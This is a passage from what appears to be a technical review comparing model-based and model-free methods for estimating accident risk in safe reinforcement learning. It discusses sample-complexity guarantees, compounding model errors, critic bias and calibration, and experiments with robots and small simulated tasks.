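| pacman | 498 | 0.0086 | 0.00058 | 10^1,801 |
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.0586 | 0.00007 | 10^5,998 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0.8667 | 0 | 10^9,947 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 1 | 0.0057 | 10^129,430 |

The model-based algorithm narrowed its interval to a width below 0.1 on six of the 16 benchmarks and made no progress on five. When it was also given the number of next states each action could lead to, it reached a width below 0.01 on 15 of them. Even a width of 0.0086 is more than eight times the ledge's risk of 0.001, so a useful guarantee for a rare danger would take considerably more data.

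The figures in the last column are theoretical requirements for a guarantee, and a critic without one could give a good estimate much sooner. Brázdil and colleagues say their main contribution is proving that a model-free guarantee is possible, and they leave special methods for rare events to future work.

Part of the model-based algorithm's advantage comes from reusing data. Its counts of where each action led remain valid when the bounds change, whereas an average of old bounds goes out of date. Keeping a count for every possible next state takes more memory and could multiply the storage by the number of states, although the difference is small when each action has only a few outcomes.

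The other part of the enormous gap in the table comes from how each algorithm constructs its guarantee, which has little to do with having a model. In *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022), Agarwal, Guha and colleagues extend the model-based approach to long-run average reward, which could measure how often a robot comes too close to people. They point out that a simple model-based method also needs astronomical amounts of data, even for systems with a handful of states, if it fixes the required precision in advance and applies it to every transition. The practical algorithms instead calculate their bounds from the data they have and concentrate on the transitions that matter most.

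### Other kinds of advance knowledge

Perez and colleagues replace p_min with a recurrence time T, which measures how long a run takes to show its permanent behaviour. A run of T steps has at least a 1 − ε chance of twice visiting every state in some group that it will never leave. For a fixed policy, they sketch a simple model-free method that makes independent runs of T steps and measures the share that fail. An error of at most 2ε requires ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs. With ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.05, an error of at most 0.01 requires about 74,000 runs.

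A guarantee without a model can therefore be practical if the policy is fixed and T is short. On the ledge, T is a few steps because every run ends quickly. But T may be very long elsewhere, and p_min constrains it little. With ten states and a p_min of 0.1, the general formula allows a T of up to about 10^12 steps. To find a good policy rather than evaluate a fixed one, Perez and colleagues use a model, and the number of samples then grows polynomially with T and the size of the problem.

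*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to know p_min but gives up the guarantee at any particular time. Its model-based algorithm works in stages, using 1/2^k as its estimate of p_min in stage k and halving both the tolerance and the permitted chance of error at each stage. Once the estimate is below the true value, enough simulation in each stage makes the policy close to optimal with high probability. The chances of error in later stages shrink so quickly that, with probability 1, the algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies, but it cannot detect whether it has reached that point.

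Palasamudram and colleagues tested a version of their method with practical adjustments on nine benchmarks. The policy's success rate typically settled by the second stage. On Dining Philosophers, a standard problem about processes that compete for shared resources, the upper and lower bounds began to converge only around stage 16. An agent may therefore be following the best available policy long before it can put tight bounds on that policy's chance of success. They leave a model-free version to future work.

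## How each kind of estimate goes wrong

More experience makes an estimate less noisy, but the estimate can still converge to the wrong value. Some errors come from how a model or critic works, or from situations the agent never enters, and more experience of the same kind doesn't remove them.

### Small errors in a long rollout

In a rollout, each predicted state is the input for the next prediction, so an error at one step affects all the later ones. Suppose a robot leans by 1 degree, and the lean grows by 10% per step, but the model predicts 8%. After one step, the prediction is off by 0.02 degrees. After 30 steps, the true lean is 17.4 degrees and the predicted lean is 10.1. If the robot falls at 15 degrees, it falls at step 29, but a 30-step rollout predicts no fall. The linear bound on the risk error doesn't help here because it depends on how often the model and the world could produce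 different next states, and in this example those states always differ slightly.

Predicted states can also drift from the training data. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, study robots that steer by camera. A world model forecasts the next images, and a second network estimates whether they show a safe state. Small forecasting errors build up until the images no longer resemble those the second network was trained on, and its risk estimates become unreliable. Mao and colleagues therefore keep adapting that network to the forecast images.

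The usual remedy is to keep rollouts short and let a critic estimate what happens afterwards. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) limits rollouts to ten steps, starts each one from a state the agent has visited, and trains a critic on the results. After ten steps, the leaning robot's model is off by only 0.4 degrees. But the fall comes later, so the critic has to predict it, and any error in the critic matters more.

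### Plans that look good because the model is wrong

A planner that searches for the best plan tends to pick one that the model is too optimistic about. Suppose ten plans each have a true risk of 0.05, and the model's estimate for each is independently either 0.01 or 0.09, with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, but there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of them is 0.01. The plan with the lowest estimate therefore almost always has five times its estimated risk. This problem is called model exploitation, and a wider search makes it worse.

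Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, looked for it in a simulated robot that had to reach a series of goals without touching hazards. The world model learned only from recorded data. At each step, a planner chose a sequence of actions and carried out the first. The planner's predicted return was the discounted reward along the plan plus a learned value for everything after it. Younger compared this prediction with the discounted return the robot then obtained.

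| Steps planned ahead | Predicted minus obtained return, across planners |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.05 to 2.19 |
| 20 | 2.20 to 2.44 |
| 30 | 2.41 to 2.56 |

Reaching a goal earns a bonus of 1, so every planner overestimated its return by the equivalent of about two goals. Younger attributes this to the learned value, which the training method is designed to push towards the better outcomes in the data. The agent learns that value from recorded steps by bootstrapping, so much of the error may come from a critic inside a model-based planner. Planners that followed the model's gradients overestimated their returns hardly more than planners that chose among random samples, so the test provides no evidence that following gradients exploits the model more.

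Another main cause of the accidents was that the planner had usually failed to find a safe plan and had no backup policy to switch to. With ten-step plans and a safety margin of at least 0.1 metres, 93–98% of each planner's violations came within ten steps of a plan that the model had rated unsafe. About two-thirds of the violations happened in the first 300 of a possible 1,000 steps. If the risk per step were constant, only about a third would fall in that period, so some of the random layouts may have been dangerous from the start.

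One result is consistent with exploitation. On the easier of two tasks, a sampling planner violated the constraint in 18% of episodes, and this rose to 26% when it could draw 128 times as many action sequences. But each figure comes from 120 episodes, so the difference could be due to chance, and a second sampling planner's violation rate barely changed.

A wider safety margin can offset some of the model's optimism. On the easier task, raising the margin from zero to 0.5 metres cut the main planner's violation rate from 57% to 7%. On the harder task, the rate fell from 37% to 13% with margins of 0.1 and 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% at 0.5, where the planner often found no nearby plan that kept the required distance. Every planner was also safer when it planned further ahead, which is a reason not to shorten rollouts too much, but Younger trained a separate model for each planning length,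 so differences between the models could also explain this.

Ensembles address exploitation more directly, because a plan that depends on one model's mistake will usually look worse in the others. Yu and colleagues train five models and a critic that estimates the worst future violation, where a positive value means the robot breaks a limit. The critic outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and in two of their four tasks an action counts as safe only if the mean plus two standard deviations is at most zero. The agent therefore rejects an action with a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, because the sum is 0.1. In the other two tasks they add one standard deviation.

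### Transitions the agent has never seen

A count model gives probability zero to anything that hasn't happened yet. Suppose the robot on the ledge has slipped twice in a row on ten occasions and recovered each time, which has a 35% chance of happening. Its model then has no path to a fall, so the estimated risk is zero from every state.

An interval model stores a range for each transition probability and uses the worst value in the range. After ten recoveries and no falls, the probability of a fall from state 2 could still be as high as 0.26 at 95% confidence. If the first two slip probabilities are known to be 0.1 each, the upper limit on the risk from the start is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.0026. This is 2.6 times the true risk, but far more useful than an estimate of zero. A simpler fix is to add one imaginary observation of each outcome, which gives a probability of 1/12 for a fall from state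 2.

Both fixes require the designer to know that a fall is possible there. They also can't replace experience of an action that the agent avoids. A robot that always holds the rail can record a million steps on the ledge without learning what happens when it lets go. A neural network's estimate won't necessarily be zero, but the network has to extrapolate from other states and actions, and its estimate may be no more accurate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, stress that a dataset can contain many views of a scene but few outcomes for a particular action in it.

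Sometimes the sensors don't show the danger. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an experiment in which a robot arm poured from an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a world model that used only a camera gave a failure probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also had a touch sensor made this mistake only once. More video of closed bottles wouldn't have helped the camera-only model, because the images don't show what is inside.

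In another of their tests, the arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it overheated. A safety filter that used only the camera failed in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also used a heat camera always succeeded. In recorded test runs, the camera-only model wrongly predicted overheating in 14.9% of cases and missed it in 1.8%. In one example, it predicted overheating even as the arm lifted the pan. A filter built on such a model can fail to lift the pan because the model rates lifting as no safer than waiting. Excessive pessimism can therefore also cause accidents when it applies to the action that would prevent them.

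For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained the model with heat images even though the robot would later have only a camera. For the rice, they adjusted the alarm threshold by conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to find a value that catches a specified share of failures. Both changes made the robot safer but more cautious. A lower threshold also stops some harmless pours from empty bottles, because they look the same on camera as dangerous ones.

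### How errors spread through a critic

A critic's errors also build up, even without rollouts, because each estimate depends on the estimate for the next state. An error near the danger therefore spreads back to all the states that lead there. With a discount factor of 0.99, an underestimate of 0.001 in every update can add up to 0.001 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.1.

The error is more likely to be an underestimate if the critic evaluates a backup policy that always picks the action with the lowest estimated risk. Such a policy tends to pick actions whose risk the critic underestimates, much as a planner exploits errors in its model. Suppose a robot passes through ten states before a danger with a true risk of 0.5. In each state it has two equally risky actions, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.02 too high or 0.02 too low. At least one of the two estimates is too low in 75%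 of cases, so the lower estimate is 0.01 too low on average. Over ten states, these errors reduce the estimated risk to 0.4.

Recovery RL reduces this bias by using two critics and taking the higher estimate for each action. In the example, the average error per state changes from −0.01 to +0.0025 if the two critics' errors are independent. *SEVI* (2026), a method for real robots, takes the higher of two critics' risk estimates and the higher of their uncertainty estimates. As with an ensemble of models, the second critic adds little if both were trained on the same poor data.

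### Too few failures and policies that change

Neural networks usually learn from small random batches of stored steps. If 20 of 200,000 stored steps ended in a failure, only about one in 39 batches of 256 steps contains a failure. On the other batches, the network can reduce its training error by predicting almost no risk anywhere. As the agent becomes safer, new failures become rarer, and a memory of limited size eventually drops the old ones. The critic may then start to predict low risk even in dangerous situations.

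Deliberately collecting failures helps, as it did in Recovery RL, but it can make the critic's output differ from the true probability of failure. If a state has a true risk of 1% and the designer trains the critic on equal numbers of safe and failed visits to it, the critic learns a risk of 50%. That may be good enough to rank actions, but the designer has to correct for the changed proportions before using the output as a probability.

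A critic's estimate can also lag behind the policy. Suppose a robot starts to walk faster and its risk in some state rises from 0.1 to 0.3. With a step size of 0.01, the critic's estimate after 50 more visits is only about 0.18. If the policy keeps changing before the estimate catches up, the estimate will keep reflecting earlier policies. Designers can reduce the lag by updating the critic more often or limiting how much the policy changes at each update.

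### Critics that overestimate on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, combined such a limit with a critic that deliberately overestimates the risk of failure. They adapted an earlier method for learning cautious reward estimates and reversed its sign. The critic's weights minimise

α(E_data[Q] − E_policy[Q]) + ½ E_data[(Q − y)²]

where Q is the estimated risk and y is the usual bootstrapped target. Both averages in the first bracket use recorded states, but E_data uses the recorded actions and E_policy uses actions that the current policy would choose. The first term therefore raises the estimates for the policy's actions and lowers them for the recorded ones. The weight α controls how strongly it does so.

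If the critic is a table, the solution for a single update is

Q(s,a) = y + α(π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1)

where π is the current policy's probability of choosing the action and μ is the action's share of the data. Suppose the robot held the rail in 90% of recorded steps but now ignores it half the time. With α at 0.05, the estimated risk of ignoring the rail rises by 0.05 × (0.5/0.1 − 1) = 0.2. The estimate for holding the rail falls by about 0.02. The critic is thus cautious on average over the actions that the policy now takes, but not for every action. The increase also depends only on how unfamiliar the action is, so an unfamiliar safe action gets the same penalty as an unfamiliar dangerous one.

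The agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and looks for one whose estimated risk is below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the least risky. For the policy that results from each update, Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ω,

failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

- χ is the designer's limit on the failure probability.
- ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, which shrinks with more data and grows as ω gets smaller.
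- Δ is the critic's average overestimate of how much an action adds to the risk.
- δ is the largest permitted change in the policy, measured by the KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities.
- ε_C is the largest average change in risk, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one.

The last term covers the drift between policy and critic. With γ at 0.99, δ at 0.01 and ε_C at 0.1, it is about 140, and no realistic overestimate would bring the bound below 1. To reduce the term to 0.01, δ would have to be about 5 × 10^−11. The theorem shows which errors matter and in which direction, but for typical discount factors it doesn't guarantee a low failure rate.

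The case for the method therefore depends on its experiments. In five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs, the method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods and earned similar or better task rewards. One earlier method, which used an ensemble of critics instead of deliberate overestimation, also reached nearly zero failures, but later in training. The results come from four training runs per method.

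Even with the limit χ set to zero, the agent failed quite often at first. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this mainly to the critic's large errors early in training. The average failure rate took about 500 episodes to drop below the chosen limits. An agent that gets only a 0/1 failure signal has to fail a few times before it can recognise danger.

Yu and colleagues later compared their method with seven others, including conservative safety critics. Their method had the fewest violations during training on all four tasks, over five runs each. It still performed well on the two tasks where they removed both the cautious estimate and the backup policy, so part of its advantage probably came from learning on the model's rollouts, which reduced how much real experience it needed.

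### Whether a 5% risk means 5%

A risk estimate is calibrated if states with an estimated risk of 5% lead to failure about 5% of the time. To test this, an experimenter groups states by their estimated risk and compares each group's average estimate with its failure rate. A designer who sets a limit on the probability of an accident needs calibrated estimates that also distinguish safe states from dangerous ones. A critic that outputs the overall failure rate for every state would pass the calibration test without making that distinction.

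Many critics aren't designed to meet this standard. *EigenSafe* (2025) points out that learned safety critics typically output substitutes, such as barrier scores, that don't correspond to the actual probability of staying safe. A heavily discounted risk doesn't correspond to an actual probability either. SEVI used 50 successful and 50 failed runs to set a separate risk threshold for each of three tasks, at 0.44, 0.61 and 0.65. These thresholds work as alarm settings, but a threshold of 0.44 doesn't correspond to a 44% chance of failure.

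Researchers more often report how well a critic separates safe cases from unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* gives its critic's accuracy and its rates of missed failures and false alarms. Doubling every estimate and the threshold would leave all three figures unchanged, so they don't measure whether the probabilities are right. Accuracy can also overstate how well a classifier works when failures are rare. In Kim and colleagues' wax test, a classifier that used camera images was 87% accurate at telling whether the wax was overheating. When the safe and unsafe groups were given equal weight, its accuracy was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

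Mao and colleagues are among the few to study calibration directly. They predict whether a simulated racing car, a balancing pole and a small physical car will stay safe over a given number of future frames. Over long horizons, predictors that forecast with a world model did better than those that estimated safety directly from past images. They then fitted a correction that turned the raw scores into probabilities with statistical guarantees. The direct predictors learn from labelled outcomes and don't bootstrap, so the result doesn't show how well a safety critic is calibrated. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses bootstrapping to calibrate robot controllers that take images and language as input.

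Wang and colleagues find evidence that poor uncertainty estimates in world models affect planning, but nothing that shows the models are calibrated on rare hazards. They also warn that a model can be calibrated on average and still be wrong about the plans that a planner selects. Few experiments in the works they review measure both the model's confidence about dangerous actions and the real risk of the chosen plans. When the danger is rare, such experiments also need many trials to produce enough failures to measure the real risk.

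Younger's data allow a rough check of this kind. A violation followed within ten steps after about 1 in 2,000 steps where the plan met the model's safety condition, and after about 1 in 30 where it failed. The condition clearly separates low risk from high risk, but it is based on predicted distance to a hazard and gives no probability to compare with these rates.

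## Foreseeing new dangers and reusing old estimates

Most of the estimates described so far depend on already recorded accidents. An engineer would prefer an agent that can avoid a danger before its first accident, and whose estimates stay useful when its task or surroundings change.

A safety critic can't predict a danger from safe experience alone. Until its data include a bad state, the danger signal is 0 at every step, so an estimate of zero everywhere fits the data perfectly.

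A model can predict dangers the agent has never met if it learns rules of motion that also hold in places the agent hasn't been. For example, a car that has driven only on an empty test track may have learned that it needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it is travelling at that speed with a wall 30 metres ahead, it can calculate that it will hit the wall, although it has never hit anything. It doesn't need to predict what happens after the impact, because its designers have specified that touching a wall is a bad state. The calculation works only if the car has that rule and brakes near the wall as it did on the track. A table of transition counts couldn't make this prediction, because it treats every state separately.

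### Looking a few steps ahead

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, built an algorithm on this idea, called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). The engineer specifies the bad states, but not the states from which an accident has become unavoidable, such as when a car is too close to a wall to stop. The algorithm assumes that once an accident is unavoidable, it happens within H* steps, whatever the agent does. For the car, H* is the time it takes to brake to a standstill. The assumption suits dangers that develop quickly. It suits slow ones less well, because a robot that has used too much of its battery to get back to its dock may have thousands of steps left before it stops.

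After entering a bad state, the agent receives a reward of −C at every step for ever. If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the penalty must satisfy

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

After an action that makes an accident unavoidable, the agent can earn at most r_max per step for H* steps, followed by −C per step forever. After an action that keeps it safe, the agent can earn at least r_min per step forever. The formula makes C large enough that the worst safe future is worth more than the best future with an accident.

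If rewards are between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and H* is 10, the penalties, discounted from the moment of the accident, must total more than about 10.6. This threshold rises to about 173 when H* is 100 and about 15,000 when H* is 500. A more distant accident needs a larger penalty because discounting shrinks the penalty more and the agent can collect more rewards before the accident.

Geibel and Wysotzki object to penalties because the remaining risk is unknown. Thomas and colleagues avoid this objection by assuming a world without chance, where the best policy under this penalty never has an accident if it starts from a safe state. Their appendix outlines an extension to worlds with chance, but the formula doesn't work as stated. It divides by qγ^H − p, where p is the risk at which an action counts as unsafe, and q is the minimum chance that such an action leads to an accident within H steps.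 They also state that q can't exceed p, which makes the divisor negative and rules out any positive penalty when r_max is at least zero. The method would need a clear gap between the risks of safe and unsafe actions, because no single penalty can separate a risk of 9.99% from one of 10% for every possible difference in reward.

The main theorem allows for an imperfect model, as long as the set of next states it predicts always includes the true one. The agent judges each action by the worst state in the set, so it never overestimates an action's value. If at least one action has a value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more under this estimate, the action with the highest value is safe. Far from the agent's experience, the sets must be large to include the true state, so often no action reaches the required value and the theorem gives no guarantee.

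The practical algorithm uses an ensemble of models and trains a critic and a policy on ten-step rollouts. Taking the worst case over the models had made the agent too cautious to explore, so the algorithm averages over them instead, and the theorem therefore doesn't cover it. Thomas and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots. Three had to move forward without falling, and the fourth had to do so without touching the ground with its head. Over five runs per method, the algorithm earned similar or better returns than four model-free methods, including Recovery RL, with a fraction of their violations. The same kind of model-based learner had more violations without the penalty.

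However, these results don't isolate the benefit of the model. SMBPO can apply the engineer's rule to any imagined state, whereas the model-free methods learn that a state is bad only when the robot enters it. The model-free critics also had a shorter horizon. With the discount factors and thresholds the researchers selected, even a perfect critic's estimate would cross the threshold only one to three steps before a certain fall. No setting they tried would have given more than four steps of warning, whereas SMBPO's rollouts were ten steps long.

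### Failing where failure is cheap

An agent can collect the failures a critic needs where they do little harm, such as in a simulator. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) does this with SQRL, the method from which Recovery RL adapted its critic. The agent first practises an easier task and trains the critic on its failures. Then, as it learns the real task, it draws several actions from its policy at each step, uses the critic to discard those with an estimated risk above a limit, and chooses from the rest. If all are above the limit, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk.

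During practice, the critic learns the risk of the filtered policy. If it learned from the agent's early random behaviour, it could rate a safe action as dangerous because of the unsafe actions that followed. The agent also favours actions just below the risk limit, which helps the critic locate the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. On a map with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell into the lava 1% of the time while learning the new task. A four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, while a robot with the same practice but no critic fell about three times as often. In the third task, a robot hand had to turn a cube further than it had in practice. With SQRL, it dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but the version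 without a critic was better at the task.

The paper also proves that the discounted failure probability stays within the limit throughout the second phase, under four assumptions:

- The critic is exact for every state and action it has experienced.
- Any step that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the limit.
- The practice data cover the states and actions that the agent meets in the new task.
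- Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

Because of the third assumption, SQRL isn't guaranteed to predict a new kind of danger. For example, if the robot practised on a flat floor, its critic has no data about stairs. The second assumption excludes rare accidents, such as a gust of wind that blows the robot off a ledge with probability 0.001 when the limit is 0.05.

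The critic's estimates can also become wrong when the world starts responding differently to actions. They describe the practice environment, and the published algorithm doesn't update them in the second phase. If the floor becomes more slippery, even a critic that was exact during practice will give the wrong risk. Srinivasan and colleagues report that the method still worked when they increased the friction under the robot's feet, so it can tolerate some change, but their theorem doesn't explain why.

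### Asking people about imagined states

SMBPO needs a rule for bad states, which can be hard to write when the agent sees only camera images. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, replace the rule with a person who judges imagined states. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

1. Train a transition model on recorded experience.
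2. Construct imagined runs and ask the person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Some runs seek the highest or lowest predicted reward, while others seek unfamiliar states or steps on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees.
3. Train the reward models on the labels, and repeat from step 2 until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
4. Let the agent plan with the transition model and the learned reward.

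Showing a person the imagined runs with the highest predicted reward helps to catch mistakes before the agent acts on them. If the reward model wrongly predicts a high reward for a dangerous action, the person sees that action in a run and can label it unsafe.

In one test, the agent trained in one corner of a map and then started from the opposite corner, next to a trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never got caught. Methods that requested labels only for states from real training runs never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. However, the labels came from a simulated user, and Reddy and colleagues designed the test so that labels from real training runs alone would miss the trap. ReQueST could request labels for any position on the map, including positions that the model didn't predict the agent would reach. The test therefore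 shows the value of labelling unvisited states more than the value of predicting where actions lead.

The experience in step 1 can also include accidents. Reddy and colleagues used random exploration, which may enter unsafe states, but they point out that the same model can be used for many later tasks.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the method with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena with a cliff at its edge, using only first-person images. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying not to fall, and the world model learned from their recordings. Contractors then spent another ten hours watching clips generated by the world model and drawing curves to rate how good or bad each moment was.

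The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. A model-free agent learned to eat all three, but it fell more than 900 times even in the best case. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer violations during training, all of them the contractors' mistakes.

The researchers then removed every recording that contained a violation, trained a new model and collected new curves. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, although its model's training data contained no falls. The contractors already knew that falling is bad and conveyed this by marking states *near* the edge as bad, so the model needed to predict only the approach to the cliff.

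This approach doesn't suit every danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where safe states are very close to ones in which the cup breaks. A designer could record drops of plastic cups and hope that the model generalises to porcelain. People must also be able to recognise the danger by sight, which they couldn't do with the opaque bottle in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

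*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces the human work in a car-racing game. A person drives inside the world model for about five minutes, deliberately leaving the road now and then. The person then compares pairs of clips, saying first whether each is safe and, if both are, which is better. About 500 comparisons took 66 minutes. Asking about safety reduced the time the car spent on the grass but also made it somewhat slower.

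The agent entered no real bad states during training, while a model-free agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass. The model-free agent was learning to maximise its score, which included only a small penalty for grass. The world model needed 600 recorded drives, and unlike in the cliff experiment, these deliberately included some unsafe driving. The labels also had to be fairly accurate. The method still worked to some extent when up to 10% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong, but failed when more than 15% were wrong.

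A network can supply the labels instead, but it needs its own training examples. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot-arm policies inside a video world model and uses a learned predictor to estimate the chance of a collision. For each group of tasks, the predictor was trained on 750 simulated runs with a collision and 750 without. With obstacles placed as in training, the arm completed 53% of its tasks without a collision, compared with 45% for the best model-free method. With obstacles in new places, the figures were 49.6% and 49.5%. The collision predictor, much like a critic, has to generalise to new layouts, and the world model gave no clear advantage on them.

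### What remains valid after a change

The ledge robot example shows which estimates stay accurate after a change. The robot starts with an accurate transition model and an accurate critic, and then one thing changes. The table gives the risk of reaching a bad state from state 0, before the robot collects any new experience.

| Change | True risk | Model's estimate | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
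| None | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| The robot starts to hold the rail after each slip | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.001 |
| Two slips in a row now count as a bad state | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Ice doubles the chance of a slip | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

When the policy changes, the robot can recalculate the risk by putting the new actions into the same model, but only if the model has already learned how likely a slip is with the rail. The critic, however, has to repeat its updates.

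When the set of bad states changes, the transition probabilities stay the same, so the robot only has to relabel the states and solve the equations again. The critic's estimate, however, is now ten times too low. If the robot has kept a record of its past steps, it can relabel them and retrain the critic without another accident, because the record already includes visits to state 2. If it has kept only the critic, it must collect new experience.

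When the dynamics change, both estimates are wrong. The model-based estimate may improve faster if the ice affects all three states equally and the model includes this fact. In that case, its relative error after 400 new steps would be about 30%, compared with about 60% for counting falls.

A change in appearance can make an agent perform worse even when the danger and the dynamics stay the same. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that their car still drove well when they changed the colour of the road or the grass alone, but did much worse when they changed both. They suggest that the reward model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger.

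### Learning which states will follow

An agent can also learn which states its policy will visit, without learning how each step leads to the next. It can then estimate the cost of a new set of bad states without new experience. Dayan (1993) introduced this idea as the successor representation in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. For a fixed policy, define

M(s,x) = the expected discounted number of visits to state x, starting from state s

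The starting state counts as a visit. If runs continue forever or stay in their final state, multiplying all the entries for s by 1 − γ makes them add up to 1. The result, called the successor measure, is a probability distribution over future states that gives more weight to states the agent will visit soon or often.

The agent can learn M with the same kind of bootstrapping that a critic uses. After moving from s to s′, it updates the entry for every state x:

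M(s,x) ← M(s,x) + η[1(s = x) + γM(s′,x) − M(s,x)]

The term 1(s = x) is 1 if the agent was in state x and 0 otherwise. The update uses the next state the agent observed, so it needs no transition probabilities. In effect, the agent learns a separate value function for each state x, with a reward of 1 for being in x.

If c(x) is the cost of a visit to x, the expected discounted cost from s is

C(s) = Σ M(s,x) c(x)

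On the original ledge every run ends quickly, so the robot can set γ to 1. From state 0, it predicts an average of 0.1 visits to state 1, 0.01 visits to state 2 and 0.001 falls. If a fall has a cost of 100 and nothing else has a cost, the expected total cost is 0.1. If the owner later assigns a cost of 5 to state 2, the robot can immediately calculate the new total as 0.1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.15, which a critic trained only on falls couldn't do.

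Like expected cost, the expected number of visits to a state counts repeats, so it doesn't always equal the probability of reaching that state. Suppose that under one policy, a cleaning robot reaches a certain tile in every run and crosses it 10 times on average. Under another policy, it reaches the tile in a fifth of runs but crosses it 50 times on average in those runs, so the expected number of visits is also 10.

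The two quantities agree if the run ends at the first bad state and γ is 1. But when the owner marks a new state as bad, the agent has usually learned M from runs that continued past it. With an exact table, it can correct for this by dividing by the number of visits expected from the bad state itself:

reach probability of x from s = M(s,x) / M(x,x)

For the cleaning robot, this gives 10/10 = 1 and 10/50 = 0.2. If γ is below 1, the same formula gives the discounted reach probability. With several bad states, the agent has to solve a small set of linear equations.

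A table is impossible when the states are camera images or continuous positions. In *γ-Models* (2020), Janner, Mordatch and Levine instead trained a network to generate a future state at a random time, with nearer times more likely. The training target is the observed next state with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise a sample that the network generates from that next state. The network can therefore generate a distant state without predicting every step in between, although errors in its own samples can still spread through training. In *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025), Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues developed a training method that keeps such predictions accurate over longer horizons.

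The share of generated states that are bad can be a misleading measure of risk. With γ at 0.99, a collision that is certain to happen on the next step but lasts only one step will appear in 1% of the samples. If the robot stays in a bad state after the collision, every sample will be bad.

*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for learning how an agent's pattern of state visits varies from run to run. The agent can then calculate the whole distribution of returns, including the tail average, for a new reward or cost signal without further training.

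Like a critic's estimates, all these predictions depend on the policy, so the agent has to learn them again when the policy changes. Predictions for rare states also need as much experience as a critic's estimates do. If the policy has never led the robot to a staircase, the robot's expected number of visits there is zero, however dangerous the staircase would be under another policy.

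## Experiments that compare the two approaches

A fair experiment would change how an agent estimates risk and keep everything else the same. Goodall and Belardinelli come closest with their shield, which can estimate risk from counted transitions or with a model-free critic. In both modes the agent learns its task policy and backup policy with the same form of Q-learning, and only the risk check differs. The two modes still collect different experience, because the shield decides which actions the agent takes. A third mode uses the true transition probabilities, which shows how well the shield works without errors in the model.

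### One shield with and without a model

The tests covered nine tasks in six small simulated worlds, with ten training runs per task and method. Safety is the share of the last 100 episodes of each run that had no violation. The table shows the four tasks with results for all three modes. Each cell gives safety, then average return.

| Task | Required safety | True probabilities | Model-free critic | Learned model |
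|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 0.96 | 0.951, −21.4 | 0.961, −21.7 | 0.985, −22.9 |
| Bridge Crossing | 0.95 | 1.000, 1.00 | 0.998, 1.00 | 0.998, 1.00 |
| Colour Bomb V2, third rule | 0.99 or 0.975 | 0.997, 26.3 | 0.979, 26.5 | 0.996, 23.2 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997, 0.995 | 0.894, 0.912 | 0.984, 0.063 |

(The paper labels the model-free results only with the method's name. They can't belong to the mode with true probabilities, which has different scores in a separate table, so they must come from the critic.)

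In Media Streaming, the agent manages a data buffer that loses a packet with probability 0.7 at each of 40 steps. It can refill the buffer quickly for a penalty of 1 or slowly for no penalty, and the buffer must never run empty. The agent met the limit almost exactly with the critic, but with the learned model it was more cautious than necessary and used about one extra fast refill per episode.

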